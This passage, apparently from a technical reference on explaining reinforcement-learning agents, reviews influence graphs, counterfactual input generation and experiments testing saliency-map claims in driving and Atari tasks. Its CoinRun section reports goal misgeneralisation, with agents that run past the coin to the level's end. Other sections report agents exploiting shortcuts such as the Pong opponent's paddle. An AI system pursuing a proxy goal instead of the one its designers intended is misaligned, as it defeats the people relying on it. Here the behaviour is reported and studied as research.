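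The answer depends on how a path's weights are combined. Besides adding them, one could take the smallest, as maximum flow does for a single path, or multiply them:

| Route from pedestrian to agent | Sum | Smallest weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lead car | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Through the pedestrian's own next state | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

Only the sum favours the pedestrian's own path. Adding is the hardest of the three to justify, because a strong first edge can make up for a second edge that passes on almost nothing. For example, a path with weights of 0.7 and 0.05 would score higher than one with 0.35 and 0.35, although its weakest edge is only a seventh as strong.

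Flow has a different weakness, which affects the highlighted time steps. A chain of ten edges, each with weight 0.3, carries a flow of 0.3, the same as a single edge, whereas multiplying the weights would give about 0.000006. An object from ten steps ago can therefore look as influential as one from the previous step, even if its influence faded long before the decision.

### Objects that have no policy

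The divergence formula compares two sets of action probabilities, so it can only measure influence on something that has a policy. In the driving task, the cars have policies but the pedestrians and traffic lights don't. In the battle task, the game's built-in AI controls the enemy units. Wu and colleagues propose masking the agent and observing how other objects' behaviour changes at the next step, but they don't say how to convert that change into a divergence.

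The system can't measure the pedestrian's influence on their own next state, 0.7 in the example, by blacking out the pedestrian in the car's camera image, because that doesn't change where the pedestrian walks. It would need a model of how pedestrians move or a simulator it can rerun without the pedestrian.

One solution is to learn a policy for the other objects. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), agents earn a reward for influencing each other's actions. Agent A's influence on agent B is the divergence between B's action probabilities given A's actual action and B's action probabilities averaged over all the actions A might have taken. In the first experiments, Jaques and colleagues took these probabilities directly from B's policy. In later experiments, each agent trained a network to predict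 the others' actions and used its predictions instead.

A similar network could supply action probabilities for pedestrians. The edges would then describe the network's predictions, which may be wrong for a particular pedestrian. If the network had learned that pedestrians usually stop for cars, the graph would show a car influencing a pedestrian who was looking at a phone and never noticed the car.

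Another solution is to predict movement directly. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) removes the agent's own car from the scene and measures how much another road user's predicted behaviour changes. This works for anything whose movement can be predicted. But if the result is a distance in metres, it can't be used in the same graph as divergences in bits, because the two can't be meaningfully added or compared. The predictor would need to output probabilities for a few options, such as stopping or walking on, so that the same formula applies to every edge.

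### Does influence flow?

Even if every edge were accurate, a path from the pedestrian through the lead car to the agent would not prove that the pedestrian influenced the agent that way. The pedestrian might cause the lead car to switch on its hazard lights, while the agent ignores the lights and slows down only because there is a car ahead. Both edges would have a positive weight, even though the pedestrian's effect on the lead car did not change the agent's behaviour.

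Using flow also means assuming that the combined influence of several edges is the sum of their separate influences. The maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of edges whose removal would cut the object off from the agent (the max-flow min-cut theorem). In the worked example, that set is the two edges into the agent, with a total capacity of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, show that causal strengths don't add up like this. They define the strength of an arrow in a causal diagram as the divergence between the system's normal behaviour and its behaviour after someone cuts the arrow and replaces the input it carried with random values. These values keep their usual frequencies but don't depend on anything else in the system.

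In one of their examples, a sender transmits several copies of the same bit to a receiver, which takes the majority value. With three copies, cutting any one arrow changes nothing, because the other two copies still form a majority. Each arrow therefore has a strength of 0, but the three together have a strength of 1 bit.

The sum can also be too large. Suppose a device outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, and the inputs always match. Cutting either arrow makes the output random, so each arrow has a strength of 1 bit. Cutting both also makes the output random, so their joint strength is 1 bit, even though their separate strengths add up to 2 bits.

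Wu and colleagues describe the maximum flow as, intuitively, the maximum possible influence through all the objects in the task. Janzing and colleagues measure average strength over many situations rather than influence on one decision, but the problem in their first example also arises in LangXRL. When a pedestrian and a red light are each enough to make the car brake, masking either one alone gives an influence of 0. Neither gets an edge to the agent, so the maximum flow is 0 even though the two together determine the decision. The flow therefore isn't an upper limit on influence, and the interface can leave the most important entries unmarked.

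*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) describes how to measure an effect that passes through another agent. In its main example, an AI suggests a treatment and a clinician can overrule it. A different suggestion might have led to a better result only because the clinician would have responded differently, not because the treatment itself was better. To separate the two, the method first works out what the clinician would have done if the AI had made the alternative suggestion. It then considers a case in which the clinician does that but the AI acts as it actually did. The difference between the outcome in this case and the actual outcome is the effect that passed through the clinician.

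Adapted to the braking car, the test would go like this:

1. Run the scene with the pedestrian staying on the kerb, and record how the lead car moves.
2. Run the scene as it actually happened.
3. Run it again with the pedestrian crossing, but make the lead car move as it did in the first run.

If the agent brakes in the second run but not in the third, the pedestrian influenced it through the lead car. This avoids the hazard-light problem, because in that case the agent would brake in both runs. The driving simulator Wu and colleagues used should allow such runs, although they would take longer than looking up a path in a finished graph.

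Triantafyllou and colleagues show that, in general, recorded data cannot determine the size of the effect without further assumptions. Their method also requires a model of how each event depends on earlier events and on chance. *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems* (2015) defines measures of how much information passes along a causal path between recorded time series. These measures would suit a question about the agent's general behaviour better than one about a single decision.

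Maximum flow could still be a useful approximation. Abnar and Zuidema (*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, 2020) applied it to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Transformers also have layers, and their attention weights determine how much each position draws on each position in the layer below. Abnar and Zuidema computed the flow from the final layer back to each word of a sentence and compared it with the effect of blanking out that word.

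The test model predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between flow and the effect of blanking averaged 0.70, compared with 0.29 for the final layer's raw attention weights. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the paths did about as well, at 0.71. In a second model, which judged whether a text was positive or negative, flow's correlation with the gradients of the input words was only 0.14. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because their method makes many simplifying assumptions, but later work such as *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) has developed the idea.

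Wu and colleagues evaluated LangXRL with a user study and report no comparable check. They could have compared the flow scores with the effect of masking an object in all earlier frames, the slower method they had rejected. But a mismatch would be hard to interpret, because masking an object in the agent's frames misses its indirect influence. Rerunning the simulator without the object would be a better standard.

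### What a single reason leaves out

Even with a perfect graph, the sentence names only one cause. Some participants in the user study pointed out that many factors can affect a decision, and Wu and colleagues accept that naming only one is a shortcoming, since two factors may matter equally. In the worked example, the sentence leaves out the lead car because of a difference of 0.1 between two totals.

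They propose showing every path whose total weight exceeds a threshold, which the user could adjust. With a threshold of 0.75, the worked example would give both routes, and with 0.85 only the one through the pedestrian. This would be an improvement, but total weight is a poor measure when paths differ in length. Eight edges of 0.12 add up to 0.96, so a chain of weak influences from eight steps ago would rank above both routes in the example. Ranking paths by their weakest edge would avoid this and would also put the lead car first.

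The other half of the sentence has a similar problem. LangXRL fills in "to avoid the pedestrian" by finding the object that the decision affected most, which isn't necessarily the object the agent was reacting to. When a car brakes, the biggest effect may be on the car behind it, and the sentence would then say that the agent braked to make the car behind slow down. The word "to" implies a purpose, but the graph contains only effects. The second object also changes only after the decision, so the system can write the full sentence for a recorded episode. A driver deciding whether to take over would need a version based on predictions.

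A threshold on paths also can't reveal causes that are missing from the graph, such as a pedestrian and a red light that are each enough to make the car brake. To find those, a user would have to think of removing both at once.

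## When a changed input is a fair test

Suppose a LangXRL user moves a pedestrian two metres further from a car, and the car stops braking. The user will probably conclude that the policy relies on the pedestrian's distance in normal use. That conclusion is justified only if the edit changed nothing but the distance and the edited observation resembles what the policy receives in normal use.

### How the premises fail

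The first premise is part of the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, quote a version by Wachter and colleagues, in which the output would have been different if certain variables had taken other values "and all other variables had remained constant". Those other variables often can't remain constant. The survey gives the example of an explanation in which someone should get a master's degree but their age stays the same. For a driving policy, physics links speed, distance and time in much the same way.

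The second premise matters because training only shapes a network's output on observations like those it trained on. On other observations, the output is whatever the weights happen to produce. For an image classifier, one can compare an edited image with the training set. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that reinforcement learning has no ready-made dataset for this comparison, so someone has to define "realistic". Recordings of the policy are an obvious substitute, but they only include situations that its behaviour leads to. For example, recordings of a car that always brakes early will never show a pedestrian two metres away while the car is at full speed.

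An edit can satisfy one premise and fail the other. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) searched 25 million recorded frames of the arcade game Space Invaders for the nearest one in which the agent acted differently. Every frame they retrieved was genuine, but some showed a restarted game or a very different set of enemies, so a viewer couldn't tell which difference had mattered. Adversarial examples have the opposite problem. Their pixel changes are too faint to see but alter a network's output, and the game would never produce the resulting image.

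### Hiding, editing and changing the world

Hiding part of an observation tests whether the policy's output depends on anything in that part. How much the result means depends on what replaces the hidden part. Gajcin and Dusparic describe SARFA, which explains a chess program's moves by removing pieces from the board. Removing a pawn usually leaves a position that could arise in a game, but removing a king never does. Similarly, LangXRL leaves a black silhouette in a camera image, which a real camera is unlikely to record. Even with a realistic replacement, hiding a pedestrian can't show whether their distance, speed or direction mattered.

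Editing one of the policy's input variables can separate these properties. The user can lower the distance by half a metre at a time to find where the car starts to brake. However, the other variables that should change with the distance stay the same.

A user can also move the pedestrian in a simulator and let the agent observe the scene again, so that the camera image, the shadow and the distance reading all change together. This shows how the policy responds to a change in the world, but not which input it used, because a policy that relies on the distance reading could respond the same way as one that relies on the shadow. The simulator also has to be accurate, and if the user moves the pedestrian only at the current time step, the earlier frames still show the old position.

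### The same edit, two inputs

Suppose a policy receives two readings of a pedestrian's distance, taken a fifth of a second apart: 10 metres, then 8. Together they give a current distance of 8 metres and an implied speed of 8 − 10 = −2 metres per step. If the user changes the 8 to a 10 to find out whether distance matters, the implied speed also changes, from −2 to 0, so the edit doesn't test distance alone.

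Suppose policy A brakes if the latest distance is below 9 metres, and policy B brakes if the gap is closing by more than 1 metre per step.

| Readings | Current distance | Implied speed | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8 (original) | 8 | −2 | brakes | brakes |
| 10, 10 | 10 | 0 | drives on | drives on |
| 12, 10 | 10 | −2 | drives on | brakes |
| 8, 8 | 8 | 0 | brakes | drives on |

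The user's edit stops both policies from braking, so it doesn't show which one the car has. Adding 2 to both readings would show this, because it changes the current distance without changing the speed. So would changing only the earlier reading, to 8, which changes the speed alone.

Some of these edits are more realistic than others. Closing 2 metres in a fifth of a second means 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, which is the car's own speed if the pedestrian isn't moving along the road. If the policy also reads the speedometer, as the braking car at the start of this reference does, and the speedometer still reads 36 km/h, then readings of 8, 8 describe a pedestrian running ahead of the car at 36 km/h. Setting the speedometer to 0 makes the scene realistic, with a stationary car, but then the speedometer might be what changed the action. The readings 12, 10 are realistic without changing the speedometer,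 because they describe the same approach a moment earlier.

Inputs with longer histories take more care to change. The braking car receives five observations, so a test of distance alone has to shift the distance in all five. If the observations are images, someone has to redraw every frame so that the objects move plausibly between frames.

### Validity, closeness and sparsity

Several methods create the changed observation automatically, and researchers usually score the results on validity, closeness (also called proximity) and sparsity. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, define them for images as follows:

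validity = changed images that produce the intended action ÷ all changed images

closeness = 1 − Σ|sᵢ − s′ᵢ| ÷ (255·n)

sparsity = 1 − (number of values that differ) ÷ n

Here s is the original image, s′ is the changed one, and n is the number of colour values in an image. Each pixel has three colour values, each from 0 to 255.

A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values. Erasing a pedestrian who covers 300 pixels changes 900 of them. If each changes by 51, the closeness is 0.994 and the sparsity is 0.97. Brightening the whole image by a single unit, which nobody would notice, gives a closeness of 0.996 and a sparsity of 0. The two changes therefore have almost the same closeness, although one removes a person. Closeness tends to be near 1 when the important objects in an image are small.

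Readers also have to check whether a higher or lower sparsity score is better. Huber and colleagues count what stayed the same, so higher is better, whereas *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) counts the pixels that changed, so lower is better.

None of these measures requires the image to be realistic. An adversarial example can have perfect validity and excellent closeness. A program that ignored the original and returned one fixed picture for each action could also have perfect validity, though its closeness would be poor.

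### Generating a counterfactual frame

Most automatic methods for image-based agents use generative networks, which learn to produce new images that resemble their training data. Saulières found five methods for producing counterfactual states, three of which use generative adversarial networks, where one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

Olson and colleagues start with a trained agent and a large collection of its frames. An encoder compresses each frame into 16 numbers. A discriminator learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from those numbers, while the encoder learns to make the prediction as uncertain as possible. The 16 numbers therefore hold mostly information unrelated to the choice of action. A generator then learns to rebuild the frame from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities, so it must use the probabilities to fill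 in what the encoder left out. Giving it the same 16 numbers with different probabilities produces a counterfactual frame.

Simply setting the new action's probability to 1 could give poor images, because the agent rarely produces such an output. Olson and colleagues instead compress the agent's own internal representation of the frame into a point w₀, using another network called a Wasserstein autoencoder. From there they search for a nearby point w that minimises

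‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − P(a′ | w))

The first term keeps w close to the start, and the second falls as the desired action a′ becomes more likely. The action probabilities at w then go to the generator.

Generated frames can contain visible errors. One frame from the submarine game Seaquest showed two submarines, which never happened in the training data. Small objects such as shots are sometimes missing, because they cover so few pixels that leaving them out barely affects the training score. Saulières reproduces a generated Ms. Pac-Man frame in which the Ms. Pac-Man character is missing.

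Huber and colleagues identify a less visible fault. The generator's training never checks whether the agent takes the intended action when it sees the finished picture. In their tests, the agent did so only 17% to 28% of the time. Their Pac-Man agents have five actions, so a frame picked at random from a set with equal numbers of frames for each action would lead to the intended one about 20% of the time. Olson and colleagues' method scored exactly 20% for two of the three Pac-Man agents.

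GANterfactual-RL treats the task as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. Huber and colleagues sort recorded frames by the action the agent took, and train a generator to translate a frame from one group to another. A discriminator classifies the result as real or generated and predicts which action it belongs to. Training penalises the generator if the predicted action isn't the intended one, or if translating the frame back doesn't recover the original, which discourages needless changes. Before training, they remove duplicate frames and those where the agent acted at random, then balance the number of frames per action. Skipping this preparation for one Pac-Man agent cut validity from 59% to 45%.

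Validity clearly improved, ranging from 46% to 70% across five agents, and each image took about a hundredth of a second to generate. The remaining failures are unsurprising because the generator learns from the discriminator's predictions of the action instead of from the agent. It also learns which features accompany an action, and these may not cause it. For example, if Pac-Man usually moves left late in the game, when few pills remain, the generator may delete pills that don't affect the agent's choice.

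The validity test has the same flaw as the two-frame example. These agents read four frames at a time, but the generator makes only one, so Huber and colleagues copy it four times before showing it to the agent. The ghosts therefore appear to be standing still, and the agent may change its action for that reason rather than because of what the generator altered. Showing the agent four copies of each original frame would reveal how often stopping the ghosts is enough to change its action.

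Samadi and colleagues' SAFE-RL generates all four frames, and its training uses the agent's actual response to them. It also takes a saliency map and penalises changes outside the marked regions. Validity was close to 100% for all three agents on a simulated highway, but only 39% to 57% in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The counterfactuals can't serve as an independent check on the saliency map, because the generator will tend to leave unchanged any input the map misses.

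SAFE-RL made a highway agent slow down instead of speeding up by surrounding it with cars in every lane. Samadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy is rational, but it isn't clear which of the added cars were needed to change the agent's action. Growing spheres, a method for classifiers that Gajcin and Dusparic describe, finds a changed input that works, then restores the features one at a time, starting with the smallest changes, to see which changes are unnecessary. A user could similarly remove the added cars one at a time to see which are needed.

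Samadi and colleagues also retested Olson and colleagues' method and got a validity of 100% in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man for two of their three agents. Huber and colleagues had measured 17% to 28% in the same games, though with different agents and settings. More importantly, the images showed that the generator had overfitted and kept producing the same scenes, much like the program with one stock picture per action.

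### Averaging over realistic values

Another fix is to average the policy's response over realistic values of the input, as SVERL does when calculating Shapley values. For images, a generative model can fill the hidden region with plausible content.

The other inputs may almost fix the value of the input being tested. If the earlier reading is 10 metres and the speedometer shows 36 km/h, the latest reading will be close to 8 metres, perhaps between 7.8 and 8.2. Policy A brakes at every distance in that range, so its average output is the same as the original output. The latest reading therefore appears to have no influence, although policy A uses nothing else.

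Replacing both readings together is more useful. The system could draw pairs of readings from recordings in which the gap was closing at the same speed but the pedestrian was nearer or further away. This tests the effect of distance alone and keeps the inputs realistic, provided the recordings contain enough such pairs.

### Resetting the simulator

A simulator can calculate the linked changes so that the user doesn't have to. To test distance, the user restarts the scene a few steps earlier with the pedestrian 2 metres further away and lets it run to the present. The policy then receives the values 12 and 10 and a matching speedometer reading.

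Some methods automatically search the simulator for changed states. Gajcin and Dusparic recommend reaching the changed state through actions available in the environment, because the environment's rules then keep the features consistent. RACCER does this by searching for a state in which the agent would act differently. It favours states that are only a few actions away, likely under the policy, and reliably reachable despite chance events. The basic version runs a tree search over sequences of actions from the present state. RACCER-Advance also searches forward, but uses a faster evolutionary search. RACCER-Rewind searches for different past actions that would have led to a different decision now.

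*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares these three with a version of GANterfactual-RL adapted to lists of numbers. The policy moves bicycles between five stations in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. Its inputs are 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station, and it chooses where to take bikes from, where to send them and how many to move. The researchers had to add a function that returns the simulator to any intermediate state. They explained 100 decisions in which the best and worst actions had very different values.

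| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL also needed more than half a day of training beforehand. All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the decisions, but any change of action counted, even sending five bikes instead of four would have. Their closeness scores were nearly the same, all between 0.55 and 0.57.

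A state counted as plausible if no station held or lent more bikes than its capacity and no shortage reached that capacity. RACCER's perfect scores are unsurprising because the simulator enforces its own rules. The 82% for GANterfactual-RL may be too high, since a generated state could pass all three checks and still contain more bikes in total than the scheme owns.

The column on changed features shows the more serious problem for anyone testing a particular input. Even the sparsest method changed about 12 of the 38 features at once. The policy could encounter the resulting states, but they don't show which of the 12 changes altered the decision. Searching through actions also limits which features can change. Moving bikes can't change the weather, so a user who suspects that the policy relies on it should set it directly.

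### Learning from unrealistic inputs

Testing a policy only on realistic observations can miss some of the inputs it depends on. The policy's network computes the same function whether or not an observation is realistic. If changing one input alone changes the action, the policy depends on that input for at least some observations, even if the changed observation could never occur. A realistic test is needed only to show that the policy depends on the input in normal use.

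A sensor fault can produce inputs that would not occur in normal use. The readings 10, 10 were a poor test of whether the car reacts to distance, but a sensor that froze at 10 metres would produce them as the car approached the pedestrian. Both policies in the example would then keep driving towards the pedestrian. A developer would want to know this, but might never discover it by searching only ordinary recordings.

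*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) gives a related reason to look beyond familiar situations. It compares ways of choosing the starting states for clips of an agent's behaviour. Starting from counterfactual states produced clips of the agent in the room where it would start at test time, while starting from random states or states where the choice of action was critical produced none.

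Flawed images can also be informative. Olson and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship. The frames they generated had visible flaws, but the ship's position never changed in them, which correctly suggested that the agent ignored the ship.

An unrealistic test does not reliably show how strongly, or in which direction, an input affects ordinary decisions. Image networks are also so prone to adversarial examples that a developer who tries enough unrealistic inputs will probably find one that changes the action. The policy's response to that input is worth fixing if a faulty sensor, unusual weather or an attacker could produce something similar.

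## What changing inputs has revealed about trained policies

Most published explanations of game-playing policies that rely on saliency heat maps were never tested by changing the game. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence about an agent, making 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only three came with an experiment. Some would have been very hard to test, such as the claim about a submarine game that a diver was "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at".

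### Three hypotheses from heat maps

Atrey and colleagues watched agents play, wrote down three hypotheses of their own and tested those. Each hypothesis had the same form: certain objects are bright in the saliency map, so the agent has learned a certain concept, which produces a certain behaviour. None held as stated. They did not test the 46 claims, although people sometimes cite the work as if it had.

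The tests used Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which the experimenter can set the position of every object. The game then draws the new screen, which avoids smudges and silhouettes. An edit can still change more than intended, which is called a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, the edit in the previous section that changed a pedestrian's distance also changed their apparent speed.

The first hypothesis concerns Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A tunnel through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows, and the heat map was bright around such a tunnel. A popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues slid the bricks sideways, the bright patch faded if the tunnel moved left and grew stronger if it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the faded patch, so the brightness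 depended on the tunnel's position.

This is good evidence against using the heat map to show that the agent aims at tunnels. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent does aim, because the experiment measured the heat map's brightness, not how often the ball went through the moved tunnel. A network could aim at tunnels on both sides and still respond more strongly to smudges on one of them.

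The second test did measure what happened to the agent. In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. The game is deterministic, so a policy could in principle use the score to look up how far along its route it is. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number up to 200 at similar intervals.
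- They froze it for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and counted down.

The agent's total reward fell by varying amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the brightness of the score over time hardly changed. For the maps made by masking objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of the four correlations as insignificant, although its table lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The conclusion still holds, since even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

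A policy that ignored the score would have played the same after the edits, so the heat map was right that the score mattered. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was doing well or about to die. The agent may also have played worse partly because the edits were unusual (no real game starts at 3,000 points), so the test is better evidence that the policy depends on the score than that it uses the score as a guide.

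The third hypothesis was that enemies become brighter on the maps as they approach, because the agent has learned to spot and avoid them. With object masking, the relationship was inconsistent from one enemy to the next even in the recordings. Atrey and colleagues say the maps made by blurring show no correlation either, but their table of recorded play has correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32 for all five enemies, so nearer enemies did tend to be somewhat brighter. When they moved the enemies, the correlation disappeared for four of the five and was −0.13 for the other. Perhaps enemies tended to be close in parts of the maze where the network was sensitive to any change. Here too the experiment measured only the enemies' brightness, so it doesn't show how well the agent avoids them.

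### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of the game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, collecting it only when they happened to bump into it. A later version of the paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

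During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" always earned the same reward, so nothing forced the agent to learn one over the other. Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often the coin moved, the less often the agents ignored it at test time. In a comment on the forum version, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a reader, adamShimi, took the chart to show that 2% was enough to cut these misses to about a third. He also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the percentage rose.

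The result seemed to conflict with Hilton and colleagues' interface, which usually showed the coin contributing positively to the value estimate. jbkjr and Langosco ran that interface's published network on the levels with moved coins, and it ignored the coin too. One reason both findings can hold is that the interface's colours explained the value estimate, which doesn't directly choose the action. But when jbkjr and Langosco ran the interface's analysis on the new levels, the coin generally stopped contributing positively to the value estimate as well. Instead of a single feature that detected coins, the analysis now found several that mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

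Jacob Hilton, the interface paper's first author, replied in a comment. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he gave several reasons to be careful with the new attributions.

The published network trained on the original CoinRun, which shows the agent's speed in grey squares, but the levels with moved coins came from the later Procgen version, which has no squares. The network therefore lost its speed reading at the same time as the coin moved. This fat-hand edit makes the changed attributions harder to interpret. The finding about behaviour doesn't depend on this network, because Koch and colleagues' own agents trained on the Procgen version and also ignored the coin.

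Hilton also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the new levels both to choose features and to calculate their contributions, so the old coin feature might still have contributed to the value, but too weakly for the method to select it. He suggested choosing features on ordinary levels and calculating their contributions on the new ones. If the coin's contribution still fell, the early layers might be detecting coins less well, or the later layers might be giving them less weight. He thought both were probably happening.

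Finally, he argued that coins could appear in most of a feature's sample images even if the feature gave coins little weight. In the original interface, a feature whose samples all contained buzzsaws often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

### Why attribution could not settle it

The later version of Koch and colleagues' paper changes the input and measures the value estimate directly. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

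Koch and colleagues then used gradient maps to find which part of the final scene raised the value. They considered only the size of each contribution, because the signs were as hard to interpret as in the CoinRun interface. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. Koch and colleagues concluded that, from the maps alone, the wall appeared more important, but the coin might still matter somewhat.

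After seeing the maps, Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable. If the wall raises the value estimate, a policy that followed the estimate should stop there. In a typical run, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went straight through and continued right. It did so in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The policy therefore moved the agent right instead of keeping it where the value estimate was highest, so even a perfectly accurate heat map of the estimate would have given a user the wrong idea of where the agent was heading.

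The same paper uses this approach to separate two properties of one object. An agent learned to find a yellow gem in a maze, where either the colour or the shape was enough to identify it. Given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went to the star. Shading the gem on a heat map could not have shown whether the agent was following colour or shape, because both occupy the same pixels.

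In another maze, agents collected keys to open chests, and a corner of the screen showed the keys they had collected. The agents sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these displayed keys, which were not part of the maze.

### The Pong opponent

In the Atari version of Pong, the computer opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so the height of its paddle is a good clue to the height of the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that when they hid the opponent, an agent that had been beating it easily could no longer return the ball. They also made importance maps for trained agents, which marked the ball and both paddles. Those maps alone would naturally suggest that the agent watches the ball and aims it past the opponent.

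The map correctly marked the opponent's paddle. The mistake was assuming that the agent used the paddle to decide where to aim, as a person playing Pong would. One of the 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues collected came from Greydanus and colleagues, who suspected from their own maps that a Pong agent had overfitted to its opponent. Their suspicion fits the later result well, although they had no experiment to support it.

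The agent could have failed because a Pong screen with no opponent was unfamiliar. A gentler test keeps the opponent visible but breaks the link between its paddle and the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) did this by making the opponent stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. Pong is played to 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. An agent trained with DQN, a standard method based on Q-values, dropped from 19 to −15, roughly from winning 21–2 to losing 21–6. Four of the other five agents also went from winning to losing. The exception, trained with a method called IMPALA, went from 9 to 6, a change small enough to be chance.

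*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes an earlier project that ran into the same problem by accident while training a Pong agent for a display where visitors could play against it. The developers first used an opponent that followed the ball only when it was approaching, almost the same rule as in the 2025 test. The agent struggled to learn and had not scored above 15 points after 10,000 training iterations. The developers then switched to an opponent that always followed the ball, but the resulting agent played no better than random against the earlier opponent or a human. They suspected that it had learned to use the opponent's paddle as an extra cue to the ball's position, and judged such agents unsuitable for the display.

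### Making the game easier

Blüml and colleagues applied this idea to many more games with HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes a game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. Most of the variations should make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, so if an agent does worse, a harder task is unlikely to be the reason.

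As a check, they had people practise 15 of the games and then play a variation of each. Average scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The agents received no extra training. To compare them across games, Blüml and colleagues calculated

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] ÷ |M − R|

where M is the agent's score in the original game, R is the score from random play, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the variation. A change of −100% means the agent does no better than random play. The table shows some of the raw scores before and after, for DQN, IMPALA and another common method, PPO.

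| Variation | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

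In Breakout, recolouring the bricks made little difference, but recolouring the paddle and ball made DQN and PPO perform very badly. These policies clearly depend on how the paddle and ball look, though the test doesn't separate the effects of the two objects. The PPO agent receives its images in greyscale, so for that agent the edit changed only the brightness.

In Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, one agent's result was a poor guide to another's. When all the cars were stopped, IMPALA's score rose slightly and PPO's collapsed. When the cars stopped at the edge, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39 and IMPALA's fell from 33 to 11. Testing only one of these variations would have made an agent look robust even though it failed on the other.

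Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but some of their tests support this better than others. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, picking fruit and reaching her joey. Removing the monkeys also removes a source of points, so a lower score partly reflects what the agent had learned to pursue. The agents evidently failed to switch to the other sources, but that doesn't identify an input they had misused. Moving the shields in Space Invaders changes no rewards, so DQN's lower score is easier to attribute to the changed image, but it may only show that the network gives poor outputs for unfamiliar images. Pong is the strongest case for a shortcut because the opponent's programming explains what the agent could have learned, and different edits to the opponent had the same effect.

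Giving agents a list of objects instead of pixels helped them handle colour changes, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. The most robust of these object-based agents, SCoBots, lost about 20% of their performance overall. Knowing which objects a policy receives therefore does not guarantee that it uses them for the right purpose.

### Choosing what to change

Testing without highlighting is difficult in practice because someone has to think of the right test. Few people would suspect that a maze-playing agent depended on the score display. The heat map in Amidar gave a reason to test this, though it didn't show how the agent used the score. Koch and colleagues also needed both highlighting and testing. Comparing images showed that the end of the level raised the value, and the gradient maps highlighted the wall. Making the wall permeable then showed that the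 policy didn't stop where the value was highest.

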